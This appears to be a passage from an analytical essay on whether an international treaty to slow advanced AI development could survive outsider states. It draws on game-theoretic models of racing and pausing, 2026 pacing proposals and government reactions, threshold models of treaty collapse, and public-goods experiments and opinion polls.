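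The essay makes a good case that two frightened states could keep an agreement with each other, but it is less reassuring about an outsider. Only the first system matters in its model, so a state that joins a race adds no danger and should always join. Its author notes in a comment that mutual restraint could become the only equilibrium if the loser's system could also cause the disaster. If each racer's system has an independent chance q of causing disaster, restraint pays against a racing rival once q exceeds 1/d. With d at 9, that threshold is 11%, barely above the 10% at which the trust game begins.

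None of these models shows whether a second project adds that much danger, which is an empirical question. If the first superintelligence could prevent all later ones, as the essay assumes, a second project would add less danger. It could still add some by finishing first with less care than its rival would have taken, or by making its rival hurry.

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own premise that a superintelligence could defeat any army. They argue that such a system would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of, that rivals might go to war to stop it, and that the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They therefore see the race as a trust game. But they also give an example of a state that should build anyway, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers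 Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A treaty that a rival has not signed can leave its signatories in this position. Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on verification, which can reassure signatories about one another but is little help against an outsider that races openly.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. In that game, mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They first lower mutual racing to 1 because a race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They then lower racing alone to 3 because a leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing is then no longer always better, because racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint.

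But a state facing a rival that races still gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race whatever the other state does. They call this case unrealistic because a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and cooperation and deterrence can also dissuade it. Refusing to join a treaty doesn't prove that a state will race regardless, but it makes the case harder to dismiss. Grace (2026) questions the race more directly in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

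The strongest counterargument is in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a state's choice between deploying a powerful system and letting its rival deploy first. Suppose deployment costs 10 and carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 1,000. If there is no disaster, the first state to deploy gains 100 and the second gains nothing. The first state's expected payoff is 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, and the other's is −100, so deploying first is better by 80. If the disaster loss were 10,000, the payoffs would be −920 and −1,000, and deploying first would still be better by 80. A worse disaster increases the expected loss but doesn't make deploying less attractive, because a state faces the same risk if its rival deploys. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

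Tan attributes the contrast with Abraham and colleagues to timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, when a state can still hope that its rival will hold back, whereas the states in Tan's model assume that the rival is already accelerating. Tan's model better fits an outsider that is already racing when a treaty comes into force.

The danger cancels only if disaster is equally likely whoever deploys and the rival would deploy immediately if the state waited. In Tan's model, safety improves with time spent on research, so waiting reduces the danger if it also delays the rival. The chance of disaster may also differ because one state is more competent. If a state thinks its rival's system has a 20% chance of disaster and its own 10%, its advantage from deploying first rises from 80 to 180 when disaster means a loss of 1,000. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour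 premium". By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system had only a 5% chance of disaster would hold back if the loss exceeded 1,600, but few governments are likely to believe that their rival is more careful than they are.

### When the outsider sees less danger

These models mostly assume that both sides see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, warnings by researchers, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes founded since. But most of the polls are American, and a government needs much less conviction to found an institute than to give up a race. This evidence doesn't show what a particular outsider believes.

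Disagreement about the risk can leave one state racing outside a treaty even if no state is ahead. Suppose the signatories act as one, and both they and the outsider think that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each racer's system has an independent chance of causing a disaster. The signatories put that chance at 20% and the outsider puts it at 5%. The outsider then expects 0.5 from racing while the signatories hold back, compared with 0 from a joint pause. The signatories expect −2.6 if they hold back while it races and −3.2 if they race too, so they hold back even though the outsider races.

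By their own estimate, they are still far worse off than under a joint pause, which would give them a payoff of 0. They therefore have a strong interest in persuading the outsider of the danger. The outsider may not believe them, because a rival that wanted to keep its lead would issue the same warnings.

An outsider that sees little danger will probably also take little care, and this can push the signatories back towards racing. Suppose, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, that a racing outsider would have a 30% chance of losing control if it won, and a racing signatory 15%. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would still pause, but only if K exceeded 1.5 rather than 1.0. A signatory that was level with the outsider, however, would increase the danger by pausing. The chance of disaster would rise from 22.5% if both raced to 24.5% if only the outsider did, because the careless side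 would be more likely to win. Greater fear of a disaster would therefore give that signatory more reason to race.

A frightened signatory might also try to stop the outsider, an option missing from models that include only racing and pausing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Both countries' economies grow fastest when they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium in the single-round version of the game is mutual sabotage.

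## How long a lead lets signatories hold back

A signatory that is well ahead can stop racing, let the outsider close part of the gap, and start again before the outsider catches up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too. For a state with a lead, that condition starts to matter only once the lead has run down. A partial treaty can therefore hold for a while and then fail, even among states that would never accept second place.

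Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long this period might last. The model has a leader and a follower, whose AI advances along a scale from systems that can automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed covers the scale in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind.

### An outsider that races openly

Suppose that the leader has signed a treaty and stops, while the follower is an outsider that makes no secret of carrying on. It would catch up in six months if it kept its present speed, but part of that speed comes from the leader. In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it dwindles as the gap narrows. If a is the speed of the follower's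 own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower's speed is

a + δG.

Its catch-up time, or how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped, is

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

For example, suppose the follower is six steps behind and moves one step a month, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower covers the first three steps in just under four months. By then diffusion brings it only 0.4 steps a month, and the last three steps take more than eight months. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, twice the original six-month lag.

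Gan's full version lets research speed up as AI improves and as compute (the chips and data centres that a developer runs) grows. It also has a catch-up time of 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 12 months and the six-month lag are both inputs, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan derived the 81% from them. The 81% therefore shows how a six-month lag could turn into a year, but it isn't evidence that the lag would do so. If diffusion supplied only 41% of the progress of a follower six months behind, the catch-up time would be 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it would be six.

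ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* provides a rough check on the 12 months. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. If American developers stopped today, Chinese developers would reach the present American level in six or seven months at their current speed. They would probably take longer, because they would have less and less left to learn from American work, but less than 13 or 14 months, because they have already learned a lot from it. The 13-to-14-month estimate is uncertain because it relies on past relations between compute and capability and on scarce evidence about how much copying helps.

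A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the example with steps, a leader that still moves at least 0.2 steps a month never loses its lead, because a follower that has almost caught up can rely only on its own research. But slowing down leaves less time for a later halt. At half speed the gap shrinks towards 2.25 steps, and from there the leader could halt for only about seven months instead of 12. In Gan's full calibration, a leader stays ahead if it uses about 0.9% of its compute to make its systems more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. This share is so low because the follower's own research, at the same capability, is only 13% as fast as the leader's.

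Signatories could spend a year's lead on safety research. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do this research, the risk falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause. The outsider's refusal to join a 12-month pause therefore adds only two percentage points. The refusal does more harm by ruling out a longer pause. A mutual pause of 24 months would lower the risk to 7%, but a leader can't pause alone for that long without losing its lead.

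These figures assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

When the leader uses up its lead also matters. A rule that caps the risk in any one month slows the leader mostly when its systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up at that point. In Gan's simulation, such a rule raises the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97% when the leader alone adopts it. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5% of compute going to capability research and 25% to safety, lowers the risk to 41%.

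### A signatory that advances in secret

If the follower has also signed, both countries stop and the gap stays the same, but the leader can't be sure that the follower has really stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could keep up joint pacing only if hidden progress was discovered soon enough, and the countries in Gan's model face a similar limit. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader discovers the breach within that window, it can resume with some of its lead intact.

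Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and data centres during the pause, so the window shrinks even while they comply. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause faces the same gap as on the first day, but its research is twice as fast, so it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it started after two years, it would need 5.7 months.

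Whether the follower cheats depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and gets away with it, and 1.0 in an open race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6, so it would rather resume racing if it finds out in time. If the chance of discovery within the window is p, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2p,

which is no better than complying if p is at least 32%. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of inspection removes the incentive to cheat without giving much protection against a government that ignores it.

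Keeping the chance of discovery at 32% costs more as the window shrinks. If the window halves, inspectors have to work at twice the rate. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is all it gains by complying instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of inspections to each country | Value of compliance after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
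| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. Until then, cooperation and mutual racing are both possible equilibria. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pausing for five years.

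### What moves the date

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values the two countries put on survival and control, and that the dates are boundaries for the stated inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates change considerably when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
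| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind and relies only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If the cost were halved, an agreement could at least begin, because a window of about 3.5 months would then be enough.

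The last row matters because the follower in the main example is so weak. It does its own research only as fast as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute could, a disadvantage of nearly 60 to one. ChinaTalk puts the advantage of the top American developers over Chinese ones at about 16 to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of compute, so we can compare these ratios with the paper's own variations. At about 14 to one, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation is supportable only through month 8. At about six to one, it catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation is supportable only through month 2.5. With a more realistic follower and the same cost of inspection, the agreement would probably last less than a year.

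The result also depends on the assumption in Gan's game that it is decisive when the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out the full 36 months would get ahead but still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters if a country can exploit a temporary lead before the race ends.

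In the game, a race also has a 40% chance of catastrophe, half the figure in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than resume such a dangerous race, so a threat to resume would not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. With these risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

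The game models two signatories watching each other, with no outsider. Adding an outsider that races openly from six months behind would end cooperation sooner. It would draw level with the leader in month 12, so even signatories that trusted each other completely would run out of time before month 18.9. When signatories are level with each other, as A and B are, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead, so their agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation is supportable through month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never supportable if six months is enough.

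### The proposals of 2026

Gan's paper appeared during a public argument about whether the United States could risk slowing down. On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and, as Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported, Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement gives no figure for anybody's lead, but it describes every company and country as being under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories evidently did not expect a lead to relieve that pressure for long.

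Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that could overlap. Independent evaluators would work inside each AI company, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" for research on keeping AI under control.

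In this plan, the lead limits how long signatories can hold back. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, unrestrained Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites a second essay in November that put American developers rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Taken literally, the two passages mean that each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, as it would in Gan's model without diffusion, so a lead of six to 12 months would run out before a two-year delay ended. Amodei's answer is to widen the lead. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he thinks that tighter controls on chips and better security at AI companies could do this over three to five years.

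He is more doubtful about a global limit on speed, because the temptation to defect could be enormous. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement with China would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that breaking it would not give anyone an overwhelming military advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a small part of even the shorter lead.

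Others think the lead lets signatories hold back for longer. ChinaTalk argues that limits on American developers' compute or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese developers would have less new work to learn from. If American companies only held each new model back for another six months, the true gap might not shrink at all. Parrack thinks counting the lead in months understates it, because a country with nine times the compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and this advantage grows as AI takes over more of the research. Both arguments weaken if China gets many more chips.

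*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Doubling the lead, as diffusion does in Gan's calibration, would not change that conclusion. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it had to.

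### What the governments have answered

President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the companies' concerns a hoax.

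Trump did not say how large the lead was or how quickly a slowdown would shrink it. His argument requires the lead to be either so fragile that the leader can't risk slowing down or too valuable to reduce at all. Gan's model supports part of this, since any pause by the leader alone narrows the gap, but the leader could still win with a smaller lead. Qian found the same vagueness among people in Washington, who wanted the country to be further ahead before it slowed down but could not say how far ahead would be enough. Qian warns that without such a figure, people can use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down at any time.

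The administration has not rejected the whole plan. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called Amodei's moves "actually pretty sensible", as The Business Times reported in *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. According to Amodei's second essay, a later White House accord on superintelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The reaction from Beijing was also hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper also gave no figure for the American lead, but it assumed that the lead exists and that the proposal would stop it from shrinking. The complaint has some merit. Amodei wants both to pace AI and to widen the lead, and although Gan's mutual pause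 is even-handed, the follower still has to accept staying six months behind.

The two governments have nevertheless been talking. Around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the second essay. But a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country may develop AI or let one inspect the other's data centres. Wagman, writing in September, thought the two governments could go further without trusting each other. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better to comply.

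## Conditional cooperation and chains of withdrawal

Under Wagman's proposal, each of two governments would slow down only if the other did too. States in a larger treaty may likewise restrain themselves only while enough others do. An outsider could then weaken the treaty without overtaking anyone, and one departure could lead to another. The popular argument about outsiders relies on such a chain in its sixth premise, that each departure strengthens the case for the next.

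*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) uses the term "conditional cooperators" for people who contribute more to a public good when others contribute more. Such people may dislike being taken advantage of. Self-interest can have the same effect, since in the trust game each state does best by copying the other.

### How one exit can become eleven

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied groups in which each person acts once a certain number of others have, a number called that person's threshold. Schelling used this idea to explain how one ethnic group can leave a neighbourhood entirely even though most of its members would have accepted a mixed one. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot unprompted, another will join once one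 person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, only one person would riot.

A treaty can unravel in the same way. Suppose twelve states matter and eleven have signed. Then an election in one signatory brings in a government that dislikes the treaty and leaves it. The other ten signatories differ in how many outsiders they will tolerate: one state tolerates a single outsider, another tolerates two, and so on up to ten. Before the election the treaty looked secure, because all ten would tolerate one outsider. Now there are two, so the least tolerant state leaves. That makes three, so the state that tolerates two leaves. The chain continues until the last signatory, which would have tolerated ten outsiders, faces eleven and leaves too.

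If the state that tolerated two outsiders tolerates four instead, the least tolerant state still leaves, which raises the number of outsiders to three. All the remaining signatories tolerate three, so the chain stops there with nine states in the treaty. The average tolerance of the ten states has risen only from 5.5 to 5.7, and someone who knew only the average could not have predicted such different results. The surviving treaty is also fragile. If any signatory except the least tolerant of the nine left for reasons of its own, all the others would follow.

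All ten states tolerate one outsider, so the original outsider didn't drive anyone away by itself. But its absence meant that one more departure would lead to others. If it had signed, the election would have left the treaty with only one outsider, and nobody else would have left.

The chain can also run backwards. If the state that left after the election rejoined permanently, the most tolerant state would return, then the next most tolerant, until all eleven were members again. This assumes that nothing else has changed, which is doubtful if the states have been racing in the meantime.

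Free-riding alone has the opposite effect. In the ten-state pollution example, each exit makes the next one less tempting, so the departures stop once three signatories are left. If one of those three leaves, the other two still gain by keeping the treaty.

Whether foresight would stop a chain of withdrawals depends on why the states have their limits. A state that leaves hoping to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself will reconsider if it sees that they would all follow. But a state may leave because it fears the outsiders and would rather have no treaty than hold back while two rivals race. Foresight gives that state no reason to stay, and may lead more tolerant states to leave before the collapse they expect.

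The example also treats all outsiders alike. A real government might tolerate ten small outsiders but not a single powerful rival, so in a race, which states are outside probably matters more than how many.

### Contributions that wear away

Fischbacher and colleagues tested for conditional cooperation with 44 students at the University of Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four put in everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

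The students filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A throw of a die decided whose table would count in each group. Half of the students, 22 in all, gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen students gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

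This mixture could explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose that three players each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, while a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens each, the single free-rider brings their contributions down to 6.7 each in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Fischbacher and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and players may also be learning that giving doesn't pay.

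The fall in contributions is well established. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) used the same payoffs over 20 rounds, and average contributions in groups left to themselves fell from 12.4 tokens to 0.7. If states behaved like this, their effort would decline gradually, and all of them might still be signatories at the end.

### Refusing a deal that leaves someone out

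The main experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues was closer to a treaty. At the start of each round, the four players said whether they were willing to join an institution whose members had to contribute all 20 tokens. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form the institution, which required a unanimous vote. Members shared a cost of 2 tokens, while outsiders could contribute any amount.

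When each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, an institution of three gives 23.3 to each member and 44 to an outsider who contributes nothing. The members do better than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, so selfish players should accept it. In a second version, each token returned 0.65 to every player, and an institution of two was enough to make its members better off. In each version, 44 students played 20 rounds, always with the same partners. The volunteers often refused to form an institution unless everyone joined.

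| Number of volunteers | Share of votes that approved the institution, return of 0.4 | Share of votes that approved the institution, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

As a result, 83% of the institutions that formed in the first version included all four players, as did 68% in the second. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness. They see a parallel in the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States pulled out in 2001, Australia's environment minister doubted that the protocol could succeed.

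Players gave up less by refusing than it appears. They contributed something even without an institution, so in those rounds they earned about 22.5 on average in the first version and 33.6 in the second. An institution of three would have given its members only 0.8 more in the first version and 4.7 more in the second. Players may also have refused in order to press the fourth player to join in a later round. If so, this seems to have partly worked. Between the first five rounds and the last five, the share of new institutions that included everyone rose from 70% to 86% in the first version and from 48% to 60% in the second.

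The two motives would affect a treaty differently. A government that refuses as a bargaining tactic has no reason to continue once it is convinced that the outsider will never join, while one that resents the outsider may refuse even more firmly.

Even with all these refusals, the chance to form an institution raised contributions, which in the first version averaged 10.6 tokens per player, compared with 5.0 in groups without it. But with only four players, it is fairly easy to bring everyone in.

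### Coalitions among ten players

Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, studied 80 students in groups of ten. In each round, players chose whether to join a coalition, which then decided by majority vote whether its members would contribute all their tokens or none. The all-or-nothing model predicts a coalition of four if each token contributed pays 0.3 to every player, and of two if it pays 0.6. The observed average sizes were 3.5 and 5.1.

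Doubling the value of cooperation made coalitions larger, although theory predicted smaller ones. This contradicts the paradox of cooperation, which holds that large treaties form mainly where they achieve little. Burger and Kolstad say they have no good explanation for the result. They had only four groups at each level of return, and coalitions shrank towards the end of the game. Coalitions raised contributions from 29% to 38% of the tokens at the lower return and from 53% to 58% at the higher, but this effect is not statistically significant without the two sessions in which the coalition game came first.

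Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested a setup very close to the ten-state pollution model. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. In one version, coalition members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition. In another, they had to contribute only half as much, which in theory should have attracted six members instead of three. In a third, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and all members had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed.

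| Experiment | Terms | Predicted members | Average members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, groups of four | Return of 0.4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| | Return of 0.65 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Burger and Kolstad, groups of ten | Return of 0.3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| | Return of 0.6 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Dannenberg and colleagues, groups of ten | Full contribution | 3 | 3.5 |
| | Half contribution | 6 | 3.2 |
| | Lowest proposal binds all members | 3 | 5.1 |

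The small coalitions of the theory therefore appeared in groups of ten when the terms were fixed and the return was modest. Coalitions were larger than predicted when cooperation paid well or members set their own terms, and in groups of four, where volunteers could hold out for full membership. (In the last row, other sizes are possible in theory, but three is the natural prediction if everyone proposes the minimum that is best for the members.)

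Larger coalitions did not always achieve much more. When members set their own terms, they contributed on average 83% of what would have been best for them as a group, and less than that in the larger coalitions. Contributions across all ten players averaged 12.3 units with no coalition, 12.1 when members had to contribute fully, and 14.8 when the lowest proposal bound the members. The average was 22.1 when Dannenberg and colleagues required all ten players to take part in setting the minimum. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), a later version of their paper, finds that the trade-off between participation and commitment confirms the theory's rather pessimistic conclusions.

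Dannenberg and colleagues also provide the most direct test of a chain of withdrawal, by checking whether the size of the coalition in one round affected a player's decision to join in the next. After a round with a small coalition, players should be less willing to join if departures encourage further departures, but more willing if free-riding is the main motive. The size of the last coalition had no significant effect either way. Habit mattered instead, as players who had joined before tended to join again. However, some players may have reacted one way and some the other, so that the effects cancelled out.

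### Voters whose neighbours pollute more

Opposite reactions cancel out in surveys about the climate. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analysed a 2009 poll that asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less. On average, 79% said yes, while 21% wanted to do only as much as other countries. In a second poll, covering 16 rich and poor countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did.

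Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do if most others used more, less or the same amount of fossil fuel. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. The score did not fall if other countries used more. When the scenario changed from steady use by other countries to a small increase, 7% of respondents wanted the United States to do less to cut its own use and 9% wanted it to do more, often to make up for the damage.

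These answers suggest that good behaviour abroad spreads more easily than bad behaviour, which is the opposite of what a chain of withdrawal would require. Tingley and Tomz suggest less encouraging reasons for the asymmetry. Some respondents may not have been making any sacrifice they could withdraw, and others may have opposed burning more fuel because of local smog. The sample also leaned left, although Republicans reacted much as Democrats did.

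A larger experiment reached a similar conclusion. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) gave about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States varying information on what other countries were doing. Both publics had strong preferences about how much others should contribute, but they concluded that support for the agreement would probably survive other countries' failure to keep their commitments. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, based on experiments in ten major emitting countries, found that a government's promise to act raises support for ambitious policy abroad only if the promise is unconditional.

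Half of the students in the Zurich experiment were conditional cooperators, compared with a fifth of the respondents in the first of these polls. Part of the gap probably arises because being generous in a survey costs no money. Tingley and Tomz looked for this effect and found that people who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally as people who did not. This doesn't rule out the effect, because those people only expected higher bills and weren't yet paying them.

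Citizens who would not pollute more to punish a polluting country may still want to punish it in other ways. Tingley and Tomz found considerable support for economic sanctions and public shaming, especially against a country that was breaking a treaty. A non-signatory breaks no treaty, so there would probably be less support for punishing it than for punishing a signatory that cheats.

### Americans and a pause without China

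In July and August 2025, 67% of Americans favoured a temporary halt to developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Only 16% were opposed, and the question did not mention China.

Public support for caution on AI seems to hold even when pollsters mention rivals. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most voters wanted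 stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead.

These questions are about rules or a general approach, though, and either would be a much smaller sacrifice than a halt that China ignored. A proper test would be to ask one group about a pause that included China and a similar group about a pause that did not. The closest of these polls is an older one in which America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, though half still wanted limits. The warning changed a substantial minority of minds, but this was a single poll with a pointed prompt, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed the purpose of the question.

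It is also unclear what respondents think a pause would put at risk. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Three times as many named China as named the United States, although many were unsure. ChinaTalk and Amodei, however, both put American developers at least six months ahead. A voter who thinks China already leads may easily accept "losing the lead" because they see no lead to lose. The same voter might be much more alarmed by a pause that let China pull further ahead.

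### From students to governments

In all the laboratory games, an outsider could become richer than the members but could not use its wealth against them. A student who stayed in a coalition while others left lost a few tokens, whereas a government that holds back while a rival builds more powerful weapons may lose the ability to defend itself. The experiments therefore probably understate how readily a signatory would leave because of a dangerous outsider. The climate surveys have the same weakness, since burning more coal does not enable a country to invade its neighbours.

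Other differences make cooperation harder in the laboratory than between governments. The students in these experiments were anonymous and could not inspect each other or offer trade and aid in return for joining. Governments can do these things and have months to decide. They also have more reason than a student to overlook unfairness when a treaty is worth a great deal to them. But in a democracy, voters may resent a non-signatory even if diplomats do not.

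The surveys also cover thousands of people, whereas a treaty on advanced AI might have only a handful of important members. In the twelve-state example, raising one state's tolerance from two outsiders to four saved the treaty. The average attitude of students or voters therefore cannot show whether a chain of withdrawals would start. That would require knowing how many outsiders the least tolerant governments would accept, and those governments have a reason to understate the number.

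Simulation games include the rivalry that laboratory games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, participants play the United States, China and leading AI companies as they compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players often reached international agreements, but even when they had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. They frequently stole AI systems or the secrets behind them. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

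In this account, cheating by signatories threatens agreements at least as much as states that stay out. The military attacks are also an option missing from threshold models, in which a state that runs out of patience can only leave. A signatory that can attack an outsider's project might stay in the treaty and try to enforce it on everyone.

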